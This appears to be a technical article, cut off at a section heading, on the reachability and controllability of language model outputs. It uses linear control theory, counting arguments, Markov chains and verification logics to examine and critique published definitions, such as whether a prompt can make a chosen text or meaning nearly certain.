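# Reachability and controllability of language model states

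## Language models as dynamical systems

Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how an outside input changes a system's behaviour over time. Engineers use it for autopilots, cruise control and power grids. Before designing a controller, they need to know which states an input can bring the system into, and from which starting points. Since 2023, researchers have asked whether a suitable input can bring a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into any chosen state.

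The first two papers on the subject appeared in 2023. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) was prompted by the early months of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, when users managed to steer conversations until the bot produced text that ordinary readers found spooky or outrageous. Soatto and colleagues knew of no earlier formal treatment of the question. Five months later, in *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) could name only that paper as earlier work, and they disagreed with its definition of a state. Soatto and colleagues consider only "meaningful" sentences, roughly those that somebody could have written and posted on the Internet. Bhargava and colleagues object that this makes the results hard to use in practice, and they allow every sequence of tokens, including gibberish.

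### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

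The number $T$ is the temperature. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the top candidates. With two candidates whose logits are 2 and 1, the first has probability 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and 0.62 at temperature 2. The program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In the limit of zero temperature, called greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, so generation is deterministic.

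The model's context window consists of the tokens it takes into account at one time, and the context length, $C$, is the maximum number of tokens the window can hold.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, in which every position draws information from the positions before it, and another step that transforms each vector separately. The vector at a given layer and position is called the hidden state, or the activations, at that point. The model computes the logits from the last position's vector after the last layer. Each layer's computation depends on the weights, which are numbers that are set during training and do not change in ordinary use.

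### Reachability in a system with two variables

The vocabulary of control theory is easiest to learn on a system much smaller than a language model. Take two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a single input $u$ that an operator chooses afresh at every step $k$:

$$x_1(k+1) = x_1(k) + u(k), \qquad x_2(k+1) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_2(k) + u(k)$$

The pair $(x_1, x_2)$ is the state because, together with future inputs, it determines how the system evolves. The sequence of states over time is the trajectory. An output is whatever an observer measures, which may be only one of the two numbers.

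Suppose both variables start at zero and the operator wants the state $(1, 0)$. An input of 2 raises both variables to 2. An input of −1 at the next step then gives $x_1 = 2 - 1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1 - 1 = 0$. Any other target $(d_1, d_2)$ can also be reached in two steps, with inputs $2(d_1 - d_2)$ and $2d_2 - d_1$. The reachable set is the set of all targets that permitted inputs can produce from the given start within the allowed number of steps (the horizon). Here it is the entire plane. One input is enough to control both variables because, between inputs, the first keeps its value while the second halves.

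Without the factor ½, the system is a textbook example from Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*. Both variables now receive identical increments, so the difference $x_1 - x_2$ never changes. Starting from zero, the operator can reach only the line $x_1 = x_2$, however strong the input is and however long it lasts. Lecture slides from LTH (2019), the engineering faculty at Lund University, give a physical version with two tanks and a shared inflow. The inflow can produce any pair of levels if the tanks drain at different rates (allowing for negative inflow, as the linear model does), but not if they drain at the same rate, because the difference between the levels then shrinks at a rate the inflow doesn't affect.

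Linear systems have a complete test for reachability. A linear system with $n$ variables has the form $x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)$. The states reachable from zero in $k$ steps are the linear combinations of the columns of $B, AB, \dots, A^{k-1}B$, and by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, columns beyond $A^{n-1}B$ add no new directions. The operator can therefore reach every state if and only if the matrix $[B, AB, \dots, A^{n-1}B]$ has rank $n$. Dahleh and colleagues show that the same condition lets the operator go from any state to any other within $n$ steps. A target that can't be reached from zero in $n$ steps can't be reached from zero in more. No comparable test exists for language models, which are strongly nonlinear and take discrete inputs, and this is one reason claims about them have to include a horizon.

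How much an operator can control the output depends on the choice of output as well as on the system. In the version without the ½, the operator can produce any value if the output is $x_1$, even though most states are unreachable, but cannot affect the output if it is $x_1 - x_2$.

In classical usage, as set out in *Controllability and Observability of LTI Systems* (Żak, 2010), a system is "reachable" if an input can take it from zero to any state, and "controllable" if an input can take it from any state to zero. In discrete time, a system can be controllable without being reachable. Żak's example is equivalent to $x_1(k+1) = a\,x_2(k) + u(k)$ and $x_2(k+1) = 0$. With no input, both variables are zero after two steps, so the system is controllable, but no input can make $x_2$ equal to 1, so it is not reachable. Bhargava and colleagues use "controllable" in a stronger sense that has become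 usual for language models, meaning that every target in some stated set is reachable from every starting state in some stated set.

### The context window as the state

A language model has no memory between runs, so it computes the same probabilities whenever it is given the same tokens. Memory comes from feeding each new token back into the context window, where it affects the tokens that follow. Soatto and colleagues therefore take the contents of the window as the state of the system. They call it the "neural state", but "context state" is a plainer name, since it consists of text rather than neurons.

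With the window full, each step moves every token one place forward, drops the oldest and puts a new one at the end:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_{i+1}(t) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, C-1$$

$$x_C(t+1) = \begin{cases} u(t) & \text{if the user writes} \\ \text{a token drawn from the model} & \text{if the user writes nothing} \end{cases}$$

Engineers call this a shift register. In a window of four tokens, for example, "Book me a flight" becomes "me a flight to" when the next token is "to", and "Book" has no further influence. To represent a conversation, Soatto and colleagues let the model and the user take turns filling the last position.

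Linear control theory has a similar structure, which Żak calls controller form. All the equations but the last pass a value along from a neighbouring variable, and the input enters only the last. In discrete time, such a system is always reachable because the input adds to whatever the system's own dynamics put in the last place. The operator can therefore cancel that contribution, substitute any value and fill the whole register in $n$ steps. A chatbot's user cannot do this, because the user's token does not add to the model's token and the user cannot overwrite the places that the model has filled. Reachability is a nontrivial question here because the model fills some of the places; if the user could write at every step, they could reach any context by typing for $C$ steps.

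The number of possible context states is finite, but a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 tokens give $10^{4000}$ of them, too many to check one by one.

Bhargava and colleagues model the same process without a fixed window, so the state is a token sequence of any length. At each step the input is either a token, which is appended to the sequence, or null, in which case the model samples the next token and appends it. A readout map returns the most recent $r$ tokens as the output. An output $\mathbf{y}$ is reachable from an initial text $\mathbf{x}_0$ if some sequence of inputs makes the most recent $r$ tokens equal $\mathbf{y}$ at some step. They exclude the case in which the user types $\mathbf{y}$ directly, and focus on what the model generates immediately after the prompt.

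Language models differ from the systems of classical control theory in three ways. Their state and time are discrete, whereas a tank level or an aircraft's heading varies continuously. Their state also grows with every token, while an aircraft model has the same number of variables throughout a flight. Finally, the user and the model write in turn, one token at a time, whereas the input and the internal dynamics of an ordinary controlled system act on the state together.

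If the state grows only by appending tokens, every later state begins with $\mathbf{x}_0$, so no input can lead to a state that begins differently, and strict controllability of the state is impossible. Controllability can still be sensibly defined for the output. Bhargava and colleagues call a model output controllable if every token sequence is a reachable output from every initial text. The shift register avoids the problem because the initial text leaves the window after enough steps. The growing-state and shift-register descriptions agree for texts shorter than the window.

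The control input can come before the initial text, as when an operator places a system prompt ahead of the conversation, or after it, as when a user types below such a prompt. Bhargava and colleagues treat this as a design decision and mostly study control inputs that come first. They also assume greedy decoding for much of their analysis, so a given prompt either produces the target or does not. With random sampling, a target is θ-reachable if some input produces it with probability at least θ.

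### Which state and which input

Control can also target something other than the context. Someone who studies the inside of the network may care about a hidden state, while most users care about some property of the reply rather than the exact tokens or the activations. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) defines reachability in terms of such properties. A readout map assigns a value to each reply, such as its length in characters or a formality score, and time advances by one with each turn of the dialogue. The reachable set from an initial prompt $x_0$ after $t$ turns is the set of all values that some sequence of $t$ inputs can produce.

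Getting a model to produce text with a given property is easier than getting it to produce an exact text, because many texts share the same property. For example, many different replies have a formality score of 0.8, and any of them meets that target. Someone who can make a model produce any exact text can also achieve any formality score that some text has, but being able to control the score implies very little about being able to control the exact text.

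The input can be chosen too. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) sorts interventions into changes to the input text, the model's parameters and its activations.

| Role | Choice | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Context state | The tokens now in the window | The latest five tokens are a given phrase |
| Target | Hidden state | Activation vectors at a given layer and position | A given vector at the last position of layer 12 |
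| Target | Measured property | A number or label computed from the reply | Formality score between 0.7 and 0.8 |
| Input | Text | Prompt tokens | A user's message |
| Input | Activations | A vector added to the hidden state during a run | A push towards positive sentiment |
| Input | Weights | New values for the learned parameters | Fine-tuning on polite replies |

(Strictly speaking, a measured property is an output of the system and not a state.)

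These inputs differ in who can use them and when. The user of a commercial chatbot can only supply text. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations, requires access to the running network. Changes to the weights happen before the conversation starts. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) regard this as the main limitation of changing weights, because good behaviour depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and no training procedure can list all of those in advance. Bhargava and colleagues also mention re-ranking or adjusting the text after the model has generated it.

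### Four time axes

Even after the target and input are chosen, "step" can mean several things. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a generative model as four nested dynamical systems, each with its own kind of step. In their example, a user asks for a flight to Boston on Tuesday, the model asks whether morning or afternoon would suit, and the user answers "Morning, and a window seat." Each such exchange is a step on the interaction axis. Within one reply, each new token is a step on the generation axis. Within the computation of one token, each layer is a step on the depth axis. Within one layer, the positions in the sequence form the token axis.

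One step on a slow axis requires a complete run of the faster ones. If a reply has 11 tokens and the model has 32 layers, one step of interaction contains 11 steps of generation and 352 steps of depth. A horizon of ten steps could therefore mean ten replies, ten tokens or ten layers.

On the interaction axis, the state is the accumulated context and the input is a prompt. A model is controllable here if a user can bring the measured property of its replies to any desired value within the allowed number of turns, from any starting conversation. The user sees only the replies and cannot access the model's internals. The same description covers software agents, where a database or website may respond to the model instead of a person, and the controller cannot predict the response.

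On the generation axis, the state is the text so far, and whoever runs the model controls it through the decoding rule, the procedure that picks the next token from the model's probabilities. If any decoding rule is allowed, this kind of control is trivial, because a rule that ignores the probabilities can emit any text. It becomes meaningful once the rule is penalized for departing from what the model would have generated. Each intervention also changes the text that all later tokens depend on, so a good rule has to take the rest of the reply into account.

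The depth axis has the activations as its state and the number of layers as its horizon. In ordinary use nothing enters from outside once the prompt is in: the activations pass from layer to layer under fixed weights. Amo Alonso and Pavone add an input $u_\ell$ after layer $\ell$:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + u_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = \mathcal{B}_{\ell+1}(\tilde{h}_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activations and $\mathcal{B}_{\ell+1}$ is the computation of the next layer. Because $u_\ell$ may depend on the current activations, this is feedback control, in which the controller measures a feature such as toxicity or sentiment and corrects it. If the size of $u_\ell$ is unlimited, a single step can set the activations at that point to any value. A user could not necessarily produce the same activations by typing, because a prompt can produce only some of the hidden states that an added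 vector can.

Controllability on the token axis depends on the design of the architecture. In an attention step, the output at each position is a weighted sum of contributions from earlier positions. Amo Alonso and Pavone show that each weight behaves like the response of a small dynamical system to an impulse. An earlier token supplies the impulse, a transition matrix carries its effect from position to position, and a readout that depends on the current token extracts what remains. In standard attention, the transition matrix is close to the identity, so the effect does not fade with distance. In recurrent networks and state-space models, which are alternatives to attention, the effect decays. The designer chooses the form of the transition matrix, the impulse strength, the readout function and the normalization before training begins, and no prompt changes it afterwards.

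## Reaching a text with small probability and with near certainty

A model that samples its tokens at random can give many different replies to the same prompt, so a claim that a prompt reaches a text has to come with a probability. Let $P(\mathbf{y}\mid u)$ be the probability that the model, given the prompt $u$, writes exactly the text $\mathbf{y}$ and then stops. (It stops by producing the end token, a vocabulary entry that marks the end of a text.) Four claims, each stronger than the one before, are then possible:

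- $\mathbf{y}$ is reachable with positive probability if $P(\mathbf{y}\mid u) > 0$ for some permitted prompt $u$.
- $\mathbf{y}$ is θ-reachable if $P(\mathbf{y}\mid u) \geq \theta$ for some permitted $u$.
- $\mathbf{y}$ is almost certainly reachable if it is θ-reachable for a θ near 1, such as 0.95.
- $\mathbf{y}$ is reachable with probability exactly 1 if $P(\mathbf{y}\mid u) = 1$ for some permitted $u$.

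Under greedy decoding, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1, so the four claims are equivalent. They differ greatly under random sampling, where even a text with probability $10^{-300}$ satisfies the first.

In probability theory, "almost surely" means "with probability exactly 1", but Soatto and colleagues use it for $\theta \simeq 1$. Below, "almost sure" has its textbook meaning, and "almost certain" means that θ is near 1.

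### A different prompt for each text

Soatto and colleagues first consider a user who chooses only one token, $x$. The model continues from $x$ until it produces the end token, and the last $C$ tokens (a full context window) count as the result. The reachable set $\mathcal{R}(x)$ contains every text that can come out of this process, and $\mathcal{R}_\theta(x)$ contains those with probability at least θ. Their Definition 4 then calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence $\mathbf{y}$, there is an initial token $x$ such that $\mathbf{y}$ is in $\mathcal{R}_\theta(x)$, with $\theta \simeq 1$, after at most $t_{\max}$ steps. In symbols, with $\mathcal{M}$ for the meaningful sentences and $\mathcal{A}$ for the vocabulary:

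$$\forall\, \mathbf{y} \in \mathcal{M} \;\; \exists\, x \in \mathcal{A}: \quad P(\mathbf{y}\mid x) \geq \theta, \qquad \theta \simeq 1$$

The order of the quantifiers matters. "For every target there is a prompt" means that each target can have its own prompt, whereas "there is a prompt such that, for every target" means that the same prompt must work for all of them. If the targets are "yes" and "no", one instruction may produce "yes" with probability 0.99 and another may produce "no" with probability 0.99, but no single prompt can give both answers a probability above one half.

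Under ordinary sampling, any prompt gives every text some probability, so if positive probability is enough to count as reaching a text, any single prompt can reach every text. That a model could write anything is therefore a fact about the model and doesn't depend on which prompt the user chooses. Reaching a text with near certainty does depend on that choice, because the user needs a prompt that makes that particular text almost certain.

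### Why every text has some probability

At any positive temperature, the softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability, because the exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so every finite text also has a positive probability. Soatto and colleagues state this result for a "sufficiently high" temperature, but mathematically it holds at any temperature above zero.

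Training isn't needed either, since a network with random weights has the same property. Soatto and colleagues call a model "well-trained" if, for some $\theta > 0$, every text with probability at least $\theta$ is meaningful. They conclude that a well-trained model can reach any meaningful sentence, but the definition supports only the converse, that probable texts are meaningful. Any model also meets the definition if $\theta$ is higher than the probability of its most probable text, because then there are no texts to check. The conclusion is still correct for ordinary sampling, because the softmax gives every token a positive probability.

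Training encourages models to spread their probability widely. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, point out that the training penalty for a token that occurs is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A model that can't identify exactly which continuations are impossible therefore does better by leaving a little probability on all of them. Hewitt and colleagues describe its output as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform one.

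The second component produces nonsense often enough that many systems remove it. At each step they keep an allowed set $S$ of tokens, set the probability of all others to zero, and rescale:

$$P_{\text{trunc}}(x) = \begin{cases} P(x)\,/\sum_{x' \in S} P(x') & \text{if } x \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability is at least $p$. For a document that starts with "Donald", the language model GPT-2 large gives "Trump" probability 0.96, so top-p sampling with $p = 0.95$ keeps only that word. "Trump" then has probability exactly 1, and every text that continues differently has probability exactly 0. Truncation can therefore make texts unreachable and can produce exact certainty, which an untruncated softmax never gives. Hewitt and colleagues propose a rule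 that removes a token only if it is improbable both in absolute terms and relative to the spread of the distribution. This rule leaves several continuations of "Donald" possible but still gives many others probability zero.

Because the allowed set depends on the context, a text that truncation excludes after one prompt may be possible after another, such as a document about Disney cartoons. Whether any prompt allows it depends on the model. Rounding can also exclude tokens, though to a lesser extent. In single-precision arithmetic, the exponential of a number below roughly −100 rounds to zero, so a token whose logit is far enough below the top one has zero probability in practice. At low temperatures, a smaller gap between the logits is enough.

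### How probability shrinks with length

A positive probability may be too small to matter. If every token of a target has the same probability given the ones before it, the whole text has the following probability:

| Probability of each token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.9995 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

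If a prompt makes the model give each token of a 100-token text (a short paragraph) a probability of 0.99, the model still fails to write the text almost two times in three. To write it with probability 0.95, the model has to give its tokens a geometric mean probability of 0.9995, or 0.99995 for a text of 1,000 tokens. A later section covers how a prompt can push probabilities that high.

Lower temperatures make some texts more probable. Suppose that each token of a 100-token target has probability 0.99 and one other token has the remaining 0.01. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 99 to 1 up to 9,801 to 1, and raises the probability of the whole text from 0.37 to 0.99. But if the target contains the less probable token at some point, the same change cuts that token's probability from 0.01 to about 0.0001. Lowering the temperature therefore favours the text formed by taking the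 most probable token at each step, and makes most other texts less probable. As the temperature grows without limit, all tokens become equally probable. With a vocabulary of 50,000, every sequence of 100 tokens then has probability about $10^{-470}$ whatever the prompt, so the user has no influence on the output even though every sequence is reachable.

### The counting limit

Near certainty faces a further obstacle that has nothing to do with how good the model is. One run of the model produces one complete text. Different complete texts are therefore exclusive outcomes, and for any prompt $u$ their probabilities add up to at most 1:

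$$\sum_{\mathbf{y}} P(\mathbf{y}\mid u) \leq 1$$

If $m$ texts each have probability at least θ after the same prompt, then $m\theta \leq 1$, so $m \leq 1/\theta$. For example, a prompt can give at most 100 texts a probability of 0.01 or more, and at most one text a probability above one half.

A user with $N$ permitted prompts can therefore reach at most $N/\theta$ texts at level θ, and at most $N$ when θ is above one half. The number of prompts shorter than $n$ tokens, from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, is

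$$1 + V + V^2 + \dots + V^{n-1} = \frac{V^n - 1}{V - 1}$$

which is smaller than $V^n$, the number of texts with $n$ tokens. Prompts shorter than $n$ tokens cannot reach every $n$-token text with near certainty. They can't even reach a sizeable share. With a vocabulary of 50,000, prompts of up to 99 tokens can reach at most about one in 50,000 of the texts with 100 tokens, and for each token taken off the maximum prompt length the share falls by another factor of roughly 50,000.

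This limit holds for any architecture, weights and decoding rule, including greedy decoding. It applies separately to each starting context, and also to the first $n$ tokens of a longer reply, since a reply can begin with only one sequence of $n$ tokens. It doesn't determine whether longer prompts succeed. For example, the count doesn't rule out a prompt that quotes a text and asks the model to repeat it, because that prompt is longer than the text.

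Most sequences are gibberish, and excluding them as targets weakens the limit but doesn't remove it. Suppose that only one in $10^{300}$ sequences of 100 tokens is meaningful. About $10^{170}$ targets remain, and the user needs prompts of at least 37 tokens to have as many prompts as targets. The limit becomes mild only when the targets are few, for instance when any text in a broad class of meanings will do.

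### The limit applied to Definition 4

No language model can satisfy Definition 4 as it stands, because the definition lets the user choose only one token. Soatto and colleagues use a 10,000-token vocabulary for their own estimates, which gives the user 10,000 possible inputs. Each input can produce at most one complete text with a probability above one half, so the user can reach at most 10,000 texts with that probability. But the definition covers every meaningful sentence, and they count as meaningful all the compositions, completions and segments of text found on the Internet, a set they describe as infinite. Even the meaningful sentences that fit in a context window far outnumber 10,000.

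By the same argument, if a user picks only the first token, the almost-certainly reachable set has at most one member per initial token. This contradicts the paper's remark after the definition that the set "likely reduces to" the set of all meaningful sentences, which the paper calls "not very interesting".

They then let the user choose an incomplete sentence and, after that, a series of turns in a conversation. Choosing $t$ tokens gives $V^t$ possible inputs, so the counting limit alone no longer determines whether near-certain control is possible. The answer also depends on the model, and their later theorems address a version of this question.

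The remark may have seemed plausible because of another passage, where Soatto and colleagues observe that once the prompt has left the window, the model follows a random walk that can eventually reach every state. This is true under certain conditions, but it concerns a run that never stops. The reachable set of Definition 4 comes from runs that end at the first end token, and each such run yields a single text.

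### Letting the model run forever

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) contains a proof that a transformer language model, left to itself, ends its text with probability 1, and an example of a recurrent network that may not. The proof for transformers in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) uses the softmax again, to show that for a given transformer with a fixed number of layers, the probability of the end token never falls below some positive number $\varepsilon$, however long the text is. The chance that the model is still writing after $n$ tokens is then at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to zero.

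For a run to be endless, the program must treat the end token like any other and keep sampling. The context window then behaves as a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) develops this description for any model with a finite vocabulary and window. Texts shorter than the window are transient, meaning that the process passes through them while the window fills and never returns. The full windows form a single recurrent class, which the process never leaves.

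Within that class the chain is irreducible, meaning it can get from any state to any other. This also follows from the softmax, because from any full window the model has a positive probability of writing any other window over the next $C$ steps. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states a proposition for models with a fixed memory of a few tokens: if an irreducible chain doesn't cycle with a fixed period, the share of time it spends in each state $s$ converges, with probability 1, to a fixed long-run frequency $\pi(s)$. For an irreducible chain, $\pi(s)$ is positive for every $s$, so the run visits every full window infinitely often.

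Every window is therefore reachable from every prompt with probability exactly 1. This does not conflict with the counting limit, because different windows are not mutually exclusive outcomes over an endless run, where they can all appear at different times.

Reaching $s$ can take a long time, however. The average time between visits to $s$ is exactly $1/\pi(s)$ steps, and the wait from another starting point is usually of the same order, though it can be longer if the chain moves slowly between regions. For example, with fair coin tosses in place of tokens, any pattern of three tosses has frequency 1/8, so it comes up every eight tosses on average. From a fresh start, tails-heads-heads takes eight tosses on average, and three heads in a row take fourteen.

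Suppose a particular sentence has 20 tokens, and in the long run each token has probability 0.1 given the ones before it, which is generous for a sentence picked in advance. The sentence then has frequency $10^{-20}$, so it appears about once in $10^{20}$ tokens. At 100 tokens a second, that is $10^{18}$ seconds, or about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. In a stretch of a million tokens, after the chain has settled down, the expected number of appearances is $10^{-14}$. The probability of seeing the sentence at least once is therefore at most $10^{-14}$ with a horizon of a million tokens, even though it is 1 with no horizon.

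A claim of controllability therefore means very little without a horizon. The endless run reaches the sentence whatever the user typed, even if the user typed nothing. Definition 4 does include a horizon, $t_{\max}$, but Soatto and colleagues use the symbol first for the length of the context window and later for something like the length of a prompt engineer's working day.

Zekri and colleagues also ask how quickly a chain loses track of its prompt. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in $C$ steps. They prove that after $n$ steps the probability of any state differs from its long-run frequency by at most

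$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/C \rfloor - 1}$$

They tested the idea on a very small GPT-like network trained on a string of 40 zeros and ones, with a window of three digits, so the chain has only 14 states. The chain settled to its long-run frequencies in about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1, but at temperature 0.2 it had not settled after a million. So even with 14 states, how long "eventually" takes depends heavily on the decoding rule.

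The bound is of no practical use for full-sized models. The probabilities of moving to the $10^{4000}$ possible windows in the earlier example add up to 1, so the smallest is at most $10^{-4000}$, and the bound stays close to 1 until $n$ is around $10^{4000}$. When Zekri and colleagues compare the bound across models with larger windows, they set $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, which is impossibly large for windows and vocabularies of that size. Real chains may well settle much faster than the bound guarantees.

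Truncation invalidates the first step of the argument because it sets some transition probabilities to zero. Some windows may then be permanently unreachable, and there may be several recurrent classes, so that the prompt determines which one the process ends up in. *Reduction and classification of higher-order Markov chains* (2026) gives a test for chains with a fixed memory, based on which states can be reached from which. There is a single recurrent class if and only if at least one state can be reached from every state. The test requires a table of all the states, which would be too large to write down for a real context window.

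Greedy decoding is the extreme case, because each window has exactly one successor. Since the number of windows is finite, the process eventually repeats a window and then cycles forever. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports cycles in a related setting, where the state is a whole sentence and a model repeatedly rephrases its own output for 50 rounds. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". The other models tested also typically settled into a fixed sentence or a short cycle after a few rounds. With random sampling, the chains produced many more distinct sentences before any repetition. Geng and colleagues note that nothing guarantees a single recurrent class in their setting, and 50 rounds are too few to establish whether there is one.

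### Almost-sure and limit-sure reachability

Computer scientists who verify random systems have distinguished degrees of reachability for decades. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) calls a target "sure" if a player has a strategy that always reaches it, "almost sure" if the player has one that reaches it with probability 1, and "limit-sure" if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the player has one that reaches it with probability greater than $1-\varepsilon$. Reachability with positive probability is weaker than all three.

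The difference between the last two is again one of quantifiers, as Doyen and van den Bogaard (2022) make explicit in *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes*. Write $\sigma$ for the strategy, $i$ for the number of steps and $d_i^\sigma$ for the probability of being at the target after $i$ steps:

- Limit-sure: $\forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\exists \sigma \;\exists i: d_i^\sigma \geq 1-\varepsilon$
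- Almost sure: $\exists \sigma \;\forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\exists i: d_i^\sigma \geq 1-\varepsilon$
- Sure: $\exists \sigma \;\exists i \;\forall \varepsilon > 0: d_i^\sigma \geq 1-\varepsilon$

In the first two, the number of steps may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Definition 4 fits none of them because it fixes both a tolerance and a maximum number of steps before the user chooses anything.

De Alfaro and colleagues illustrate the gap between limit-sure and almost-sure with a game. A player hides behind a hill from an opponent who has one snowball. Each round, the player either stays or runs for home while the opponent either waits or throws. A player who runs with a small probability $p$ each round gets home dry with probability at least $1-p$, since the opponent is unlikely to throw in the round when the player runs, but no strategy guarantees probability 1. The gap depends on both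 sides moving at once. It disappears when players take turns, according to *A survey of stochastic omega regular games*, and also when a single player faces only chance, as in a Markov decision process.

A user talking to a chatbot is in that last position if the bot's replies depend only on a finite window and its sampling. If the user has unlimited time and can make the probability of reaching the target arbitrarily close to 1, some strategy reaches it with probability 1. Often that strategy is to keep trying. Suppose the user can restore the same context after each failure, recognizes the target and stops when it appears. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p > 0$, the user eventually succeeds with probability 1, after $1/p$ attempts on average. With $p = 0.37$, seven attempts are enough for a 95% chance of success. With $p = 10^{-6}$, the same chance requires about three million.

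With unlimited retries, positive probability and probability 1 amount to the same thing, so the classical notions can't distinguish a text that a user can get at will from one that nobody will ever see. De Alfaro and colleagues point out that the answers to their questions depend only on whether each transition has probability 0, 1 or something in between. They also show that a sure strategy reaches the target within a bounded number of rounds, while an almost-sure strategy may guarantee only a finite average number of rounds.

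For a single reply of limited length, only finitely many prompts fit in the window, so one of them gives the target its highest probability. With an untruncated softmax, that maximum is below 1, so nothing the model writes itself can be reached almost surely or limit-surely. For unlimited time, Doyen and van den Bogaard prove that if a target isn't almost surely reachable from a given state, every strategy from that state fails with probability at least $\alpha^n$, where $n$ is the number of states and $\alpha$ is the smallest positive transition probability. With $10^{4000}$ states, this bound is too small to be useful.

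In probabilistic computation tree logic, which is used in verification, the formula $P_{\geq\theta}(F\,\varphi)$ means that the system reaches a state with property $\varphi$ with probability at least θ. For a fixed prompt, this is the condition used to define θ-reachability. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, check such formulas on actual language models. Their tool starts from a given text, builds a tree of continuations up to a maximum length, and computes the probability of reaching, say, a biased sentence. To keep the tree small, it adds only the most probable tokens at each step, stopping when they cover a chosen share of the probability or reach a maximum number, and sends everything else to a dead end. For the model Gemma, three tokens cover 90% on average. But if each step keeps exactly 90%, only about 35% of the probability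 is left after ten tokens, and some of the other 65% might have led to the target.

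## Reaching a meaning instead of an exact text

A customer who asks when a shop closes learns the same thing from "We close at six", "The shop is open until 6 p.m." and dozens of other replies. Getting a chatbot to give any one of these replies is much easier than getting it to give a particular one word for word. Soatto and colleagues' main conclusions concern the easier task. They argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning with at least a small probability. They also argue that a chatbot is controllable over meanings in the stronger, almost-certain sense, so an adversary who can freely choose prompts could steer it to any meaning.

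### How grouping raises the probability

Soatto and colleagues define a meaning as an equivalence class of complete sentences, which is a set of sentences that a classifier puts in the same category (Definition 1). A function φ turns each sentence into a list of numbers, one per category, and the classifier picks the category with the highest number. Sentences in the same class may have no words in common, and none of them is the standard expression of the meaning. They say the classes have to come from outside the text. People supply them by scoring or ranking a limited number of sentences, and a trained classifier extends those judgments to new sentences.

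The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, express this with a "collapsing function" $B$ that assigns each reply $\mathbf{y}$ to one of $K$ classes. After a prompt $u$, class $k$ has probability

$$P(k\mid u) = \sum_{\mathbf{y}:\,B(\mathbf{y})=k} P(\mathbf{y}\mid u)$$

Suppose that, after some prompt, forty paraphrases of "We close at six" have a probability of 2% each. The prompt is unlikely to produce any particular one of them, but it reaches the meaning with probability 80%. Longer replies can be worded in many more ways. If a reply has ten places where either of two synonyms would do, and the model chooses evenly and independently at each, then each of the 1,024 possible wordings has a probability of about 0.1%, but the meaning is certain.

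Soatto and colleagues introduce their Definition 4 as a condition on meanings, but the formal statement requires the model to produce a particular sentence. The version for meanings is

$$\forall\, k \;\; \exists\, u: \quad P(k\mid u) \geq \theta, \qquad \theta \simeq 1$$

The counting limit also applies to meanings, because a prompt can give at most one meaning a probability above one half. But with billions of prompts and only a few hundred meanings, this limit does not prevent every meaning from being reachable.

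### The argument

The case for controllability has four premises:

- A meaning is a class of sentences under a classifier φ.
- The meaningful sentences are those that one can compose from segments of text found on the Internet.
- Today's large models, after fine-tuning on human judgments, are well-trained: there is some $\theta > 0$ such that every sentence they produce with probability θ or more is meaningful.
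- The map that takes the model from one meaning to the next is effectively a bijection, so every meaning has exactly one predecessor. This is Postulate 1.

The small-probability conclusion rests on the premise about training, and the controllability conclusion on Postulate 1. (Two theorems about the latest tokens of a conversation, which the next section covers, add formal conditions.)

The intent behind the definition of meaningful sentences is clear, but read literally, the definition may admit a good deal of gibberish. The sentences needn't be true or sensible, and how much the definition excludes depends on the length of the shortest permitted segment, which it leaves open. Soatto and colleagues rule out single tokens, since those would generate every possible sequence. But the Internet also contains one-word messages, which can be joined into "Yes. Banana. Seven. Why.", and pages of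 random characters.

### What a well-trained model can reach

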